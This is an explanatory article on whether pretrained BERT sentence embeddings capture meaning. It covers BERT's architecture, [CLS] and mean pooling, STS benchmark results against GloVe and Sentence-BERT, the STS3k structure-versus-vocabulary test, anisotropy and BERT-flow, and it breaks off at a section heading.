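# Do BERT sentence embeddings capture meaning? Evidence from similarity tests, probing, reconstruction and multilingual comparison

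## How BERT turns a sentence into one vector, and what capturing meaning could require

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It converts text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, with one vector for each word or word fragment. Programs that search, sort or compare sentences usually use a single fixed-length vector for the whole sentence, called a sentence embedding. BERT has no agreed way of producing one, so users reduce its output to a single vector themselves.

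Researchers disagree about how much of a sentence its vector preserves. The vectors do poorly on similarity tests, but other methods detect much of the sentence's wording and grammar in them. A multilingual version of BERT also raises the question of whether a sentence and its translations share one "thought space", in which the vector represents the thought regardless of language. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "capture", which can mean at least four different things. To tell these apart, we need to know something about where the vector comes from.

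### Tokens, layers and contextual vectors

BERT reads text as tokens. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, the paper that introduced the model, use a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Common words are single tokens, and the tokenizer splits other words into pieces, taking the longest piece it can find, then the next longest. For example, it splits "unaffable" into "un", "aff" and "able", according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, the documentation of bert-as-service, a once popular tool for extracting BERT vectors. The tokenizer also puts a special token, [CLS] (for "classification"), before every input and a separator token after each sentence.

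BERT then gives each token a starting vector, which is the sum of three vectors learned in training. The first depends on which token it is, the second on its position in the input, and the third on whether it belongs to the first or second sentence, since BERT can take two sentences at once. Most of this literature studies bert-base, the smaller of the two original models, which has 12 layers, 768 numbers per vector and 110 million parameters. The larger model, bert-large, has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per vector and 340 million parameters.

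The layers do the mixing. Every layer contains 12 attention heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors from each token's current vector: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, of 64 numbers each. The head's output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values of all the tokens in the input:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})}$$

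The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key. The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads, adds them to the vector that came in, and passes the result through a further small network. Twelve rounds of this leave each token with a vector that depends on everything around it, to the left as well as to the right. (That is the "bidirectional" in the name. The GPT model of the same year let each token draw only on what came before it.)

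Older systems such as GloVe assigned one fixed vector to each word in their vocabulary. BERT's vectors depend on context. Devlin's lecture slides, *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models*, illustrate the difference with "bank", which gets one vector in "open a bank account" and another in "on the river bank". Even a word with only one meaning can get different vectors because, according to a Stanford course handout, the same token enters the first layer with a different vector when its position changes.

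### The two pretraining tasks

BERT was trained on two tasks at the same time, using about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Neither task needed human labels.

In masked-word prediction, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and BERT has to predict the originals. In Devlin and colleagues' example, "my dog is hairy", the chosen token is "hairy". The program replaces it with a special mask token 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. It doesn't always use the mask token because that token never occurs in ordinary use. Including random and unchanged words also means that any word might be one BERT has to predict, so it has to keep a good contextual vector for every word. To make a prediction, BERT feeds the final vector at the chosen position into a layer that assigns a probability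 to every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the correct token.

In next-sentence prediction, BERT receives two stretches of text joined into one input. Half the time, the second stretch followed the first in the source, and half the time it was chosen at random from elsewhere. BERT uses the final vector at the [CLS] position to predict whether the second stretch followed the first.

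Neither pretraining task compares one sentence's vector with another's. The masked-word task uses individual token vectors and doesn't need a summary of the sentence. The next-sentence task does use a single vector, but that vector covers a pair of sentences that were input together, and it only has to support a yes-or-no answer about whether they were adjacent. Pretraining therefore never penalizes BERT for placing two paraphrases far apart when each is embedded alone. If distances between its sentence vectors follow meaning at all, they do so as a by-product.

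The "sentences" in BERT's pretraining were also arbitrary spans of text, typically much longer than a real sentence, and they always came in pairs. BERT can process a single four-word sentence, but such an input differs from those it was pretrained on.

### One sentence, two embeddings

When BERT is given "my dog is hairy" by itself, it reads six tokens, counting [CLS] in front and the separator behind. Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers, and each of the 12 layers turns the six vectors into six new ones. The final output is a table of six rows and 768 columns, or 4,608 numbers. A sentence twice as long would give a table about twice as tall, which is awkward for anything that expects inputs of one size.

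Two shortcuts get from the table to one row. The simpler is to keep the [CLS] row and throw the other five away. This is the [CLS] vector, and the hope behind it is that a token with no meaning of its own, which can draw on all the others through attention, will have gathered up the sentence. The alternative is mean pooling, which averages the rows column by column:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

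where $h_i$ is the final vector of token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens, here six. Averaging ignores the order of the rows. It doesn't follow that the result ignores word order, because each row already carries traces of its position and its neighbours. Whether enough of those traces survives the averaging is something only measurement can settle.

Either way the answer has 768 numbers, whether the input was four words or the 512 tokens that BERT can take at most.

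Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the [CLS] vector "is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning", because it was trained on next-sentence prediction. The same paper calls this vector the "aggregate sequence representation" for classification tasks, but that description applies to BERT after fine-tuning.

Two researchers can both report results for "the [CLS] vector" and mean different vectors, because the software can return two. Hugging Face distributes the model, and its current documentation, *BERT*, describes the plain last-layer vector for the [CLS] position and a "pooler output", which is the same vector after one more layer whose weights were trained on next-sentence prediction. Older versions of the documentation warned that the pooler output was usually a poor summary of an input's meaning and suggested averaging instead. In a forum post, *BertModel.forward()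 output caveat removed?*, a user quotes the warning and asks why it was removed.

The choice of layer can also vary. By default, bert-as-service averaged the token vectors from the second-to-last layer. The rationale was that the last layer is too close to the pretraining tasks and the first is too close to plain word vectors. The tool could also take the maximum of each column instead of the mean. So "the BERT embedding of a sentence" can refer to several different vectors, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

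### Pretrained BERT and BERT trained further

Devlin and colleagues intended people to fine-tune BERT, which means adding a small output layer for a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and continuing to train all the model's parameters on labelled examples. The [CLS] vector is a sensible choice for this use because the new training can reshape it to suit the task.

Fine-tuning can also train the sentence embeddings directly. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, run two sentences separately through the same BERT, pool each into a vector, $u$ and $v$, and train a classifier on $u$, $v$ and the difference $|u-v|$ to decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. This training also updates BERT, which changes the vectors it produces. The method was designed to make comparing sentences faster. Standard BERT compares two sentences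 by taking both as one input, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes 49,995,000 runs, about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. With embeddings, BERT runs only 10,000 times, once per sentence, and comparing the resulting vectors takes little computation.

"Pretrained BERT" here always means the model as Google released it, with no further training of its parameters. Fine-tuning changes those parameters, so a fine-tuned model's vectors are evidence of what further training can achieve, but only weak evidence of what the original vectors contained. Training a separate classifier on top of BERT while keeping BERT's own parameters frozen leaves the embeddings unchanged.

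### Comparing two embeddings

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} = \frac{\sum_{k} u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so doubling every number in $u$ leaves it unchanged.

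Researchers test whether cosines follow meaning by comparing them with human judgements. In semantic textual similarity (STS) benchmarks, people score how similar pairs of sentences are in meaning, usually from 0 to 5. The standard measure of agreement is Spearman rank correlation, which compares the ranking of the pairs by human score with their ranking by cosine. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Papers often multiply the figure by 100.

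Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose people score three sentence pairs 4.8, 2.5 and 0.4, and the cosines are 0.93, 0.91 and 0.88. The correlation is 1, even though 0.88 looks far too high for two unrelated sentences. The bert-as-service documentation similarly advises users to check whether A is closer to B than to C, and not to read anything into a cosine being above 0.9.

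### Four senses of "captured"

Doubts about sentence embeddings are older than BERT. In June 2014 Raymond Mooney, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave the opening invited talk at a workshop on semantic parsing, the conversion of sentences into logical formulas. ACL's *Workshop Program* (2014) lists the talk as "Semantic Parsing: Past, Present, and Future". People remember it for his remark that you can't "cram the meaning of a whole" sentence "into a single" vector. He put an expletive before "sentence" and another before "vector", and masks both on the UT Austin page that records the line.

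In course slides from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, O'Connor uses the quip to illustrate a bottleneck in early neural translation systems, which compressed the whole source sentence into one vector before producing any output. Hisslides' remedy is to keep several vectors. BERT already does this, with one vector per token, and the compression happens later, when someone pools them.

The quip that a single vector can't hold a sentence's meaning is false as a claim about storage. A vector of 768 numbers at the usual 32 bits each has room for 24,576 bits. Picking one token out of 30,000 takes about 15 bits, so a sentence of twenty tokens needs at most 300. The quip becomes interesting only once "hold" is defined, and the evidence on BERT bears on four senses of the word.

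Information is *present* in an embedding if someone with unlimited time and computing power could recover it. Such a person could embed every possible English sentence of up to ten words and list the results in a table. Unless two sentences had exactly the same 768 numbers, they could use the table to look up the sentence behind any of these embeddings, and then work out anything that follows from that sentence. The mathematical counterpart is Shannon's mutual information, which measures how much knowing the embedding reduces uncertainty about some property, however hard that information is to extract. Presence is a weak requirement, since even a well-encrypted letter meets it.

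A property is *readable* if a simple probe can extract it, a probe being a small classifier trained on frozen embeddings. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, a paper that takes its title from Mooney, give the example of tense: train a classifier to tell from the embedding whether the main verb is past or present, and if it succeeds on new sentences, the embedding holds readable information about tense. How simple the probe must be is a choice, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build that choice into the definition. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, write the usable information that an embedding holds about a property as the difference between two errors, in shorthand

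$$U_{\mathcal V} = L_{\mathcal V}^{\text{blind}} - L_{\mathcal V}^{\text{informed}}$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is the set of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The first term is the lowest average cross-entropy these predictors can reach without the embedding, and the second is the lowest they can reach with it. If half the sentences are in the past tense, the first term is 1 bit per sentence. If the best linear probe then reaches 0.2 bits, the linearly usable information is 0.8 bits.

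With no limit on $\mathcal V$, the formula gives back Shannon's measure, so the limit accounts for any gap between the information an embedding contains and the information that can be read from it. Suppose an embedding marked the past tense by giving two of its numbers the same sign, and the present tense by giving them opposite signs. The embedding would contain the tense, and a small neural network could find it, but if the two numbers were plotted against each other, no straight line would separate past from present. Xu and colleagues point out that computation can add usable information about the input by making what is already there easier to read, although it can never add Shannon information. A later layer of BERT may therefore make readable some information that an earlier layer contained in a less accessible form.

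Meaning is *reflected in distance* if sentences with similar meanings have nearby vectors. Reimers and Gurevych define a "semantically meaningful" embedding this way, and STS benchmarks test for it. "My dog is hairy" should then be closer to "our hound has a thick coat" than to "my dog is happy", even though it shares three words with the latter. Meaning can be readable by a probe without being reflected in distance. A probe learns which of the 768 numbers are relevant to its task and ignores the others, whereas cosine similarity applies the same formula to all of them, including any that encode sentence length or punctuation. A probe could therefore recover a sentence's subject, verb and object from its embedding even if the distances between embeddings mostly depend on something else.

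Finally, information is *used* if the model's own predictions depend on it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a philosophical proposal by Harding that a pattern of activity represents a property only if it both carries information about that property and the system uses that information for its task. A probe tests only the first condition. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Testing for use requires an intervention. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of research on the model, describe a method that removes a given kind of information from BERT's vectors and checks whether its performance changes. For example, one might remove whatever distinguishes singular from plural subjects and see whether BERT still prefers "are" to "is"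 in "the dogs near the gate [blank] barking".

This last sense is hard to apply to sentence embeddings. Pretrained BERT predicts masked words from the separate token vectors and never averages them; users compute the mean-pooled vector themselves. Within the model, only the next-sentence classifier uses the last-layer [CLS] vector. Evidence that BERT uses some piece of grammar is therefore nearly always evidence about its token vectors, and extending the finding to the sentence vector requires further argument.

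## Similarity benchmarks: do sentences that mean the same get similar vectors?

Pretrained BERT's sentence vectors do badly on the standard tests of whether sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. In the best-known comparison, they scored lower than sentence vectors made by averaging one fixed vector for each word. The tests measure partly meaning and partly whether two sentences use similar words, so low scores are imperfect evidence that BERT's vectors fail to capture meaning.

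### From human ratings to a score

The most widely used test is the STS Benchmark, a set of 8,628 English sentence pairs. Cer, Diab and colleagues selected the pairs from annual competitions held from 2012 to 2017 (*SemEval-2017 Task 1*, 2017). About half the pairs come from news, and the rest from image and video captions and online forums.

The raters need no training in linguistics. They give a pair 5 if the sentences mean the same, 3 if they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, 1 if they share only a topic, and 0 if they have nothing in common. The guidelines' example of a 5 is "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin". For the 2017 pairs, five workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site rated each pair, and the organisers averaged their ratings. The pair "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a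 canoe" averaged only 1.8.

A good embedding method should therefore give the bird pair a higher cosine than the canoe pair.

The crudest method gets these two pairs the wrong way round. It gives each sentence a vector with one position for every word in the vocabulary, set to 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of different words in the two sentences, the cosine is

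$$\cos = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

The bird sentences have 6 and 8 distinct words and share only "the", "is" and "in", so their cosine is $3/\sqrt{48}$, or about 0.43. The canoe sentences have 7 distinct words each and share 6 of them, so their cosine is about 0.86.

Even so, this method does respectably overall. Cer and colleagues used it as the baseline for the 2017 competition, where its scores had an average correlation of 53.7 with the human ratings. It would have come 23rd among the 44 systems that entered all the main tracks. (The competition used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Reimers and Gurevych use Spearman's rank correlation because they had earlier found Pearson badly suited to comparing STS systems.)

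### Pretrained BERT against averaged word vectors

By 2019 researchers were using [CLS] vectors and mean-pooled BERT outputs as sentence embeddings, but Reimers and Gurevych knew of no study that had tested whether either worked well. They compared both with other methods on seven datasets: the five from the 2012 to 2016 competitions, the STS Benchmark, and the SICK relatedness ratings. None of the methods used STS ratings for training. The scores are Spearman correlations multiplied by 100.

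| Dataset | BERT, [CLS] vector | BERT, mean pooling | GloVe, averaged | Sentence-BERT base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 competition | 20.16 | 38.78 | 55.14 | 70.97 |
| 2013 competition | 30.01 | 57.98 | 70.66 | 76.53 |
| 2014 competition | 20.09 | 57.98 | 59.73 | 73.19 |
| 2015 competition | 36.88 | 63.15 | 68.25 | 79.09 |
| 2016 competition | 38.08 | 61.06 | 63.66 | 74.30 |
| STS Benchmark | 16.50 | 46.35 | 58.02 | 77.03 |
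| SICK | 42.63 | 58.40 | 53.76 | 72.91 |
| Average | 29.19 | 54.81 | 61.32 | 74.89 |

Both BERT columns use the last layer of the pretrained model, though the paper's table doesn't give the model's size. GloVe derives its word vectors from counts of which words occur near each other. Averaging them discards word order, so the two canoe sentences would differ only by "with" and "in". BERT adds context to every token vector through at least 12 layers, but it scored lower than averaged GloVe vectors on six of the seven datasets. On the seventh, SICK, mean-pooled BERT scored almost 5 points higher.

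Replacing cosine with Euclidean distance, or with the sum of the differences along each dimension, gave Reimers and Gurevych roughly the same results.

The [CLS] result counts more heavily against BERT than the mean-pooling result. Its average score is about half that of mean pooling, which fits Devlin and colleagues' warning that the vector isn't meaningful without fine-tuning. The comparison between mean pooling and GloVe is less certain because the GloVe baseline can be run in more than one way. On the STS Benchmark's test set, Cer and colleagues reported 40.6 for averaged GloVe vectors, while Reimers and Gurevych reported 58.02. The two papers used different correlation measures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them is larger than GloVe's 12-point lead over mean-pooled BERT on that dataset. It is safer to say that pretrained BERT showed no clear advantage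 over averaged word vectors than to say that it is definitely worse.

### What twenty minutes of training changed

Sentence-BERT starts from the same pretrained model and, after extra training, scores 20 points more than mean pooling. The training data are two collections of about 570,000 and 430,000 labelled sentence pairs. For each pair, a classifier uses the two sentence vectors, $u$ and $v$, and their absolute difference, $|u-v|$, to predict whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. Reimers and Gurevych went through the data once, which took less than 20 minutes. They then discarded the classifier and compared $u$ and $v$ by cosine.

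The cosines seem to improve because of the difference term, even though the training labels contain no similarity ratings. This term, $|u-v|$, lists how far apart the two vectors are along each dimension. When the classifier received only $u$ and $v$, the resulting embeddings scored 66.04 on the STS Benchmark's development set, and adding $|u-v|$ raised this to 80.78. According to Reimers and Gurevych, the term leads training to bring similar pairs closer together and push dissimilar pairs apart.

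In the same experiments, a version of Sentence-BERT that used the [CLS] vector instead of mean pooling scored 79.80 on the development set, only a point lower. So the [CLS] vector can represent a sentence well, but pretraining alone hadn't made the distances between these vectors reflect meaning.

Sentence-BERT's training may have added information about meaning or rearranged what the vectors already held. Tests that don't rely on cosine similarity can help distinguish these possibilities. Reimers and Gurevych also ran SentEval, in which a simple linear classifier works from the frozen embeddings. Its seven tasks include judging whether a film review is positive and identifying what type of answer a question calls for. Mean-pooled pretrained BERT averaged 84.94% accuracy and the [CLS] vector 84.66%, both ahead of GloVe's 81.52%. Sentence-BERT base reached 87.41%.

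The [CLS] vector was nearly useless for ranking pairs by cosine, but it was almost as good as mean pooling once a classifier could weight its dimensions differently. The pretrained vectors therefore already contained much of the information the classifiers needed, but the distances between them didn't reflect it.

Sentence-BERT base scored 3 to 5 points higher than mean-pooled BERT on three sentiment tasks and matched it on separating subjective from objective sentences. Its only loss was on classifying questions by type, where accuracy was 89.6%, against 92.8% for mean-pooled BERT. Training that gives similar vectors to sentences whose claims about the world agree may blur other distinctions, such as the kind of answer a question calls for.

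An older system, InferSent, helps separate the contribution of the inference labels from that of BERT's pretraining. InferSent learned from the same kind of inference pairs and also embedded each sentence separately, but it started from GloVe vectors and an untrained network. It averaged 65.01 on the seven STS datasets, against 74.89 for Sentence-BERT base. The 10-point gap suggests that the inference labels alone can't account for Sentence-BERT's score, though it doesn't measure the effect of pretraining exactly, because the networks also differ in design.

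Much of the change can therefore fairly be called rearrangement, but this isn't proven. The training updated every layer of BERT, so it could have moved details into the pooled vector that only the separate token vectors held before. The labels also added human judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. Corrections that leave BERT's parameters unchanged and only counteract the crowding of its vectors, known as anisotropy, test this more directly.

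Some of the gain may also come from test sentences that resemble the training data. The larger inference collection consists of image captions, as do 525 of the 1,379 pairs in the STS Benchmark's test set. The organisers built 125 of those pairs from sentences in that collection, although they paired the sentences differently so that the inference labels wouldn't reveal the ratings. This resemblance can't explain the whole gain, since Sentence-BERT also improved on datasets with plenty of news and forum text.

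### Reading two sentences together or apart

When standard BERT takes both sentences as one input, attention can compare them word by word. With embeddings, each sentence becomes 768 numbers before the comparison starts, so the comparison can only use information contained in those numbers.

On ordinary STS data, embedding the two sentences separately loses little compared with reading them jointly. When Reimers and Gurevych trained base models of both kinds on the STS Benchmark's own ratings, they scored about the same, 84.30 for joint reading and 84.67 for separate embeddings. When the models were first trained on the inference pairs, joint reading scored higher, 88.33 to 85.35.

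A harder dataset shows a bigger difference when models are tested on a topic they weren't trained on. It contains 6,000 pairs of arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, also rated from 0 to 5. To get a high rating, two arguments have to make similar claims and give similar reasons, and they often do so in quite different words. When the training data covered all three topics, joint reading scored 74.84 and separate embeddings 74.13. When the models were trained on two topics and tested on the third, the scores fell to 57.23 and 50.65. The large models scored 60.34 and 53.10 on the unseen topic.

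A model that reads both arguments together can compare their claims directly, even if it has never seen the topic. The embedding method has to encode each argument separately and still give similar arguments nearby vectors. This is some evidence that using a single vector for each argument reduces accuracy on unfamiliar topics. But Reimers and Gurevych think two training topics may be too few for the embedding method to perform as well as the other model. With only three topics in all, the experiment can't show whether the gap comes from the single-vector format or from a shortage of training data.

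### What the ratings leave out

An STS rating reduces every kind of difference between two sentences to one number. Cer and colleagues list a pair about a girl in water, with goggles and a swimming cap in one sentence and without them in the other. The descriptions contradict each other, but raters gave the pair 3.0, the same rating as a pair that broadly agrees but has some important information missing. *One Model to Rule them all* (2017), a thesis on multilingual language processing, makes the same point about negation and treats similarity ratings as a complement to tests of whether one sentence implies another. An embedding could match the human ratings perfectly and still be unreliable for judging whether two statements can both be true.

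Four of the five leading systems that Cer and colleagues examined rated the goggles pair between 4.0 and 4.8. Four of the five also rated the canoe pair 4.6 or higher, while people rated it 1.8. These systems were among the best in the competition, so such mistakes evidently lowered their overall scores only slightly. In most STS pairs, sentences with similar words also have similar meanings.

Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2025), in *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, measured how well word similarity alone performs on the STS Benchmark. They averaged fixed word vectors from ConceptNet, with no information about word order or grammar, and scored 68.9 on the test set. The best neural network they tested on it, a much larger kind of model that needs more computation, scored 83.6. They also criticise the benchmark's sentences. In the caption portion, for instance, 3,218 of 6,500 sentences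 have no verb except "is", so they contain little structure that a model could get wrong.

Averaged word vectors do fairly well on the benchmark without any grasp of grammar, so a need for subtle grammar can't explain why pretrained BERT failed in the 2019 results. The raw distances between its sentence vectors didn't even reflect how similar the sentences' words were. Sentence-BERT's high scores that year are compatible with an embedding that mostly tracks vocabulary.

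### A dataset that sets structure against vocabulary

To separate the two, Fodor and colleagues wrote 2,800 sentence pairs by hand for a dataset called STS3k. Every sentence has a single clause, with no pronouns, proper names or explicit negation. They kept ratings from 501 native English speakers, who each judged 110 pairs on a seven-point scale, so every pair has about 20 ratings. The raters agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.953 between the average ratings from two random halves of the group, after a standard correction for the smaller samples.

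In 1,065 of the pairs, shared words and shared meaning go together much as they do in older datasets. The other 1,735 are adversarial, designed to mislead any method that relies on vocabulary. Most of these are of two kinds. In 914 pairs, words are swapped, as in "The professor asked the student for help" and "The student asked the professor for help". In another 679, one sentence adds detail, as when a plane crash in the desert becomes the crash of a cargo plane in a rocky desert, near an oasis, at night. People judge that added detail changes the meaning less than a swap does. A method that compares only words ranks them the other way round, because a swap keeps nearly all the words while added detail brings in new ones.

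These are the Spearman correlations with human ratings, again multiplied by 100:

| Method | STS Benchmark test set | STS3k, ordinary pairs | STS3k, adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged ConceptNet word vectors | 68.9 | 80.0 | −29.1 |
| Sentence-BERT's method on MPNet | 83.6 | 86.6 | 14.5 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 83.5 | 89.0 | 18.4 |
| DefSent | 81.2 | 86.8 | 49.4 |
| Role-by-role comparison | not tested | 65.2 | 64.7 |

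Averaged word vectors scored below zero, which means they ranked the adversarial pairs roughly in reverse. The two mainstream embedding models scored higher, at 14.5 and 18.4, but these are very low scores for models that look almost interchangeable with human raters on ordinary pairs. DefSent, which learned to match words with their dictionary definitions, scored well above both, and Fodor and colleagues don't know why.

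The last row is their own method, which uses a parser to find who acts, what they act on, where, when and so on. Instead of a single sentence embedding, it uses a separate averaged word vector for each role and compares the two sentences one role at a time. It was the most accurate method in the table on the adversarial pairs and the least accurate on the ordinary ones. The test somewhat favoured it, since many of the adversarial pairs consist of exactly the role changes it is designed to detect, and the researchers corrected some of the parser's output by hand. Still, the result shows that human ratings follow sentence structure in a way that a fairly simple program can detect.

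A single vector can do better on these pairs if the training data includes pairs like them. The MPNet model reached about 80 to 85 after fine-tuning on a random sample of the whole dataset, but only about 40 on the adversarial pairs after fine-tuning on the ordinary pairs alone. So the low scores in the table don't mean that a single vector can't represent sentence structure. Training on typical similarity data does little to make a model's distances reflect structure, because comparing vocabulary is enough to get most of the answers right.

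None of these models is BERT as Google released it. MPNet is a different pretrained network, and OpenAI's embeddings come from a larger network, so the STS3k results are evidence about what similarity training produces. For pretrained BERT, researchers have to use role-reversal tests, which swap who did what to whom.

### Embedding benchmarks in late 2026

Embedding models now score far higher on the older kind of STS test than anything in the 2019 comparison. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) tested 26 embedding models on ten STS tasks and found a best average of 88.8. The best of ten large language models, which read both sentences and gave a rating, averaged 88.5, a statistical tie. Seven of the ten tasks are samples from the same datasets that Reimers and Gurevych used, so the objection about shared vocabulary still applies. STS is now only one of ten types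 of task in the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which also covers search and clustering. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) counts 162 tasks in the MTEB suites it used, covering more than 250 languages. Its comparisons exclude any model trained on more than a quarter of the test data. The model it introduces, a small one from Google, scores 87.48 on the STS Benchmark, where mean-pooled pretrained BERT scored 46.35. Like the BERT embedding, it averages its token vectors and produces 768 numbers for each sentence. Its higher score comes largely from its training, which includes a term that spreads the vectors of unrelated texts apart.

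## Why distances between BERT vectors mislead

Cosine similarity treats all 768 numbers in a BERT vector alike, so a few large ones that depend on punctuation or word frequency can determine which sentences count as similar. Several studies have found such distortions in pretrained BERT. Adjusting the vectors without changing the model makes up much of BERT's shortfall on similarity tests, so its poor results in 2019 were partly due to the distance measure. Researchers disagree about which distortion is most harmful.

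### Vectors crowded into a narrow cone

If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine between two random ones would be 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between bert-base-cased vectors for words picked at random from different sentences. It was above 0 in every layer, and it generally rose in the higher layers but fell in the last. This crowding is called anisotropy, and it is usually pictured as a narrow cone containing all the vectors. GPT-2 was more extreme, with an average of about 0.6 in its middle layers and close to 1 in its last.

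Anisotropy makes a single cosine hard to interpret. Suppose the vectors for "dog" in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If BERT's vectors were evenly spread, that would mean context hardly changes the word's vector. But if the vectors for randomly chosen words have an average cosine of 0.99, then two uses of "dog" are, on average, less alike than two unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the random-pair average before drawing conclusions.

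Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the crowding to a single dimension, one of the 768 numbers in each vector. Across 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, they found an average cosine of 0.51 in the second-to-last layer of a 12-layer BERT and 0.37 in the last. The average was 0.13 or less for GloVe and for word2vec, another system of fixed word vectors. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate each dimension's contribution. One dimension accounted for 88% of the average in BERT's second-to-last layer and 69% in the last.

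That dimension also largely determined which pairs scored as similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed it, the cosines computed from the other 767 dimensions explained only 5% of the variation in the original cosines in the second-to-last layer, and 21% in the last. In all four models they tested, such dimensions took unusual values at full stops, at the first position in the input, or both. Rescaling every dimension to the same average and spread brought the cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in nearly all layers, though not in BERT's early ones.

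These measurements are of single tokens. Mean pooling should make the crowding worse, because averaging a sentence's tokens cancels some of their differences and keeps what they share.

### A worked example with three numbers

Crowding and misranking are separate problems, which is easier to see with invented vectors of three numbers each. The first number is an offset that every sentence shares, the second represents meaning and the third represents punctuation:

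$$s_1 = (10, 1, 3), \qquad s_2 = (10, 1, -3), \qquad s_3 = (10, -1, 3)$$

Sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ mean the same but have different punctuation, while $s_1$ and $s_3$ have the same punctuation but different meanings. All three vectors have length $\sqrt{110}$, so

$$\cos(s_1,s_2) = \frac{100+1-9}{110} \approx 0.84, \qquad \cos(s_1,s_3) = \frac{100-1+9}{110} \approx 0.98$$

Both cosines are high, and they are in the wrong order. Removing coordinates shows which one causes which problem.

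| Coordinates compared | $s_1$ and $s_2$, same meaning | $s_1$ and $s_3$, different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Without the offset | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| Without punctuation | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Without either | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Removing the offset eliminates the crowding but leaves the order wrong. Removing the punctuation coordinate corrects the order, even though both cosines stay close to 1. STS scores depend only on the order, so a shared offset does no harm by itself. Timkey and van Schijndel similarly point out that a dimension with roughly the same large value for every token raises all the cosines, while the other dimensions determine how they differ. BERT's dominant dimension has a large average and also varies a great deal, so it acts like both the offset and the punctuation coordinate.

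### Word frequency and BERT-flow

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, asked whether BERT's sentence vectors contain too little meaning or whether cosine similarity fails to bring it out. They first argue that pretraining ought to give similar contexts similar vectors. To predict a masked word, BERT compares the vector $h_c$ at the masked position with a vector $w_x$ for each word $x$ in the vocabulary. In a well-trained model, approximately,

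$$h_c \cdot w_x \approx \mathrm{PMI}(x,c) + \log p(x) + \lambda_c$$

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often the word occurs in context $c$ than chance would predict, and $\lambda_c$ depends only on the context. Two contexts that suit the same words should therefore be near the same word vectors, and so near each other. The problem is the middle term, $\log p(x)$, which depends on how common the word is, regardless of how well it fits the context.

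The length and spacing of BERT's vocabulary vectors vary with word frequency. Li and colleagues found that the vectors of the 100 most common words have an average length of 0.95, compared with 1.45 for words outside the 5,000 most common. These rarer words are also farther from their three nearest neighbours, at an average distance of 1.30, compared with 0.77 for the 100 most common words. Li and colleagues suggest that meaning is poorly defined in the gaps around rare words, and that averaging token vectors can place a sentence in one of these gaps. Their evidence for this is indirect, because they measured vocabulary vectors as a stand-in for vectors in context.

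Their remedy, BERT-flow, leaves BERT's parameters alone and trains a separate function $g$ that converts each sentence vector $u$ into a new vector $z = g(u)$ of the same size. Training maximises

$$\log p_Z(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial u}\right|$$

averaged over a collection of sentences. Here $p_Z$ is the density of a standard Gaussian, a round cloud centred on zero with the same spread in every direction. The first term rewards a map that makes the new vectors resemble this cloud. On its own, it would be highest if every vector landed at the centre, so the second term penalises the map for squeezing vectors together.

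The map is designed to be reversible. Its main step splits the vector into two parts, $a$ and $b$, keeps $a$ unchanged and adds a function of $a$ to $b$, giving $b' = b + m(a)$. Because $a$ is unchanged, subtracting $m(a)$ from $b'$ recovers $b$ exactly, however complicated $m$ is. The full map combines several such steps with reorderings and rescalings, which are also reversible.

### Where BERT-flow helped and where it didn't

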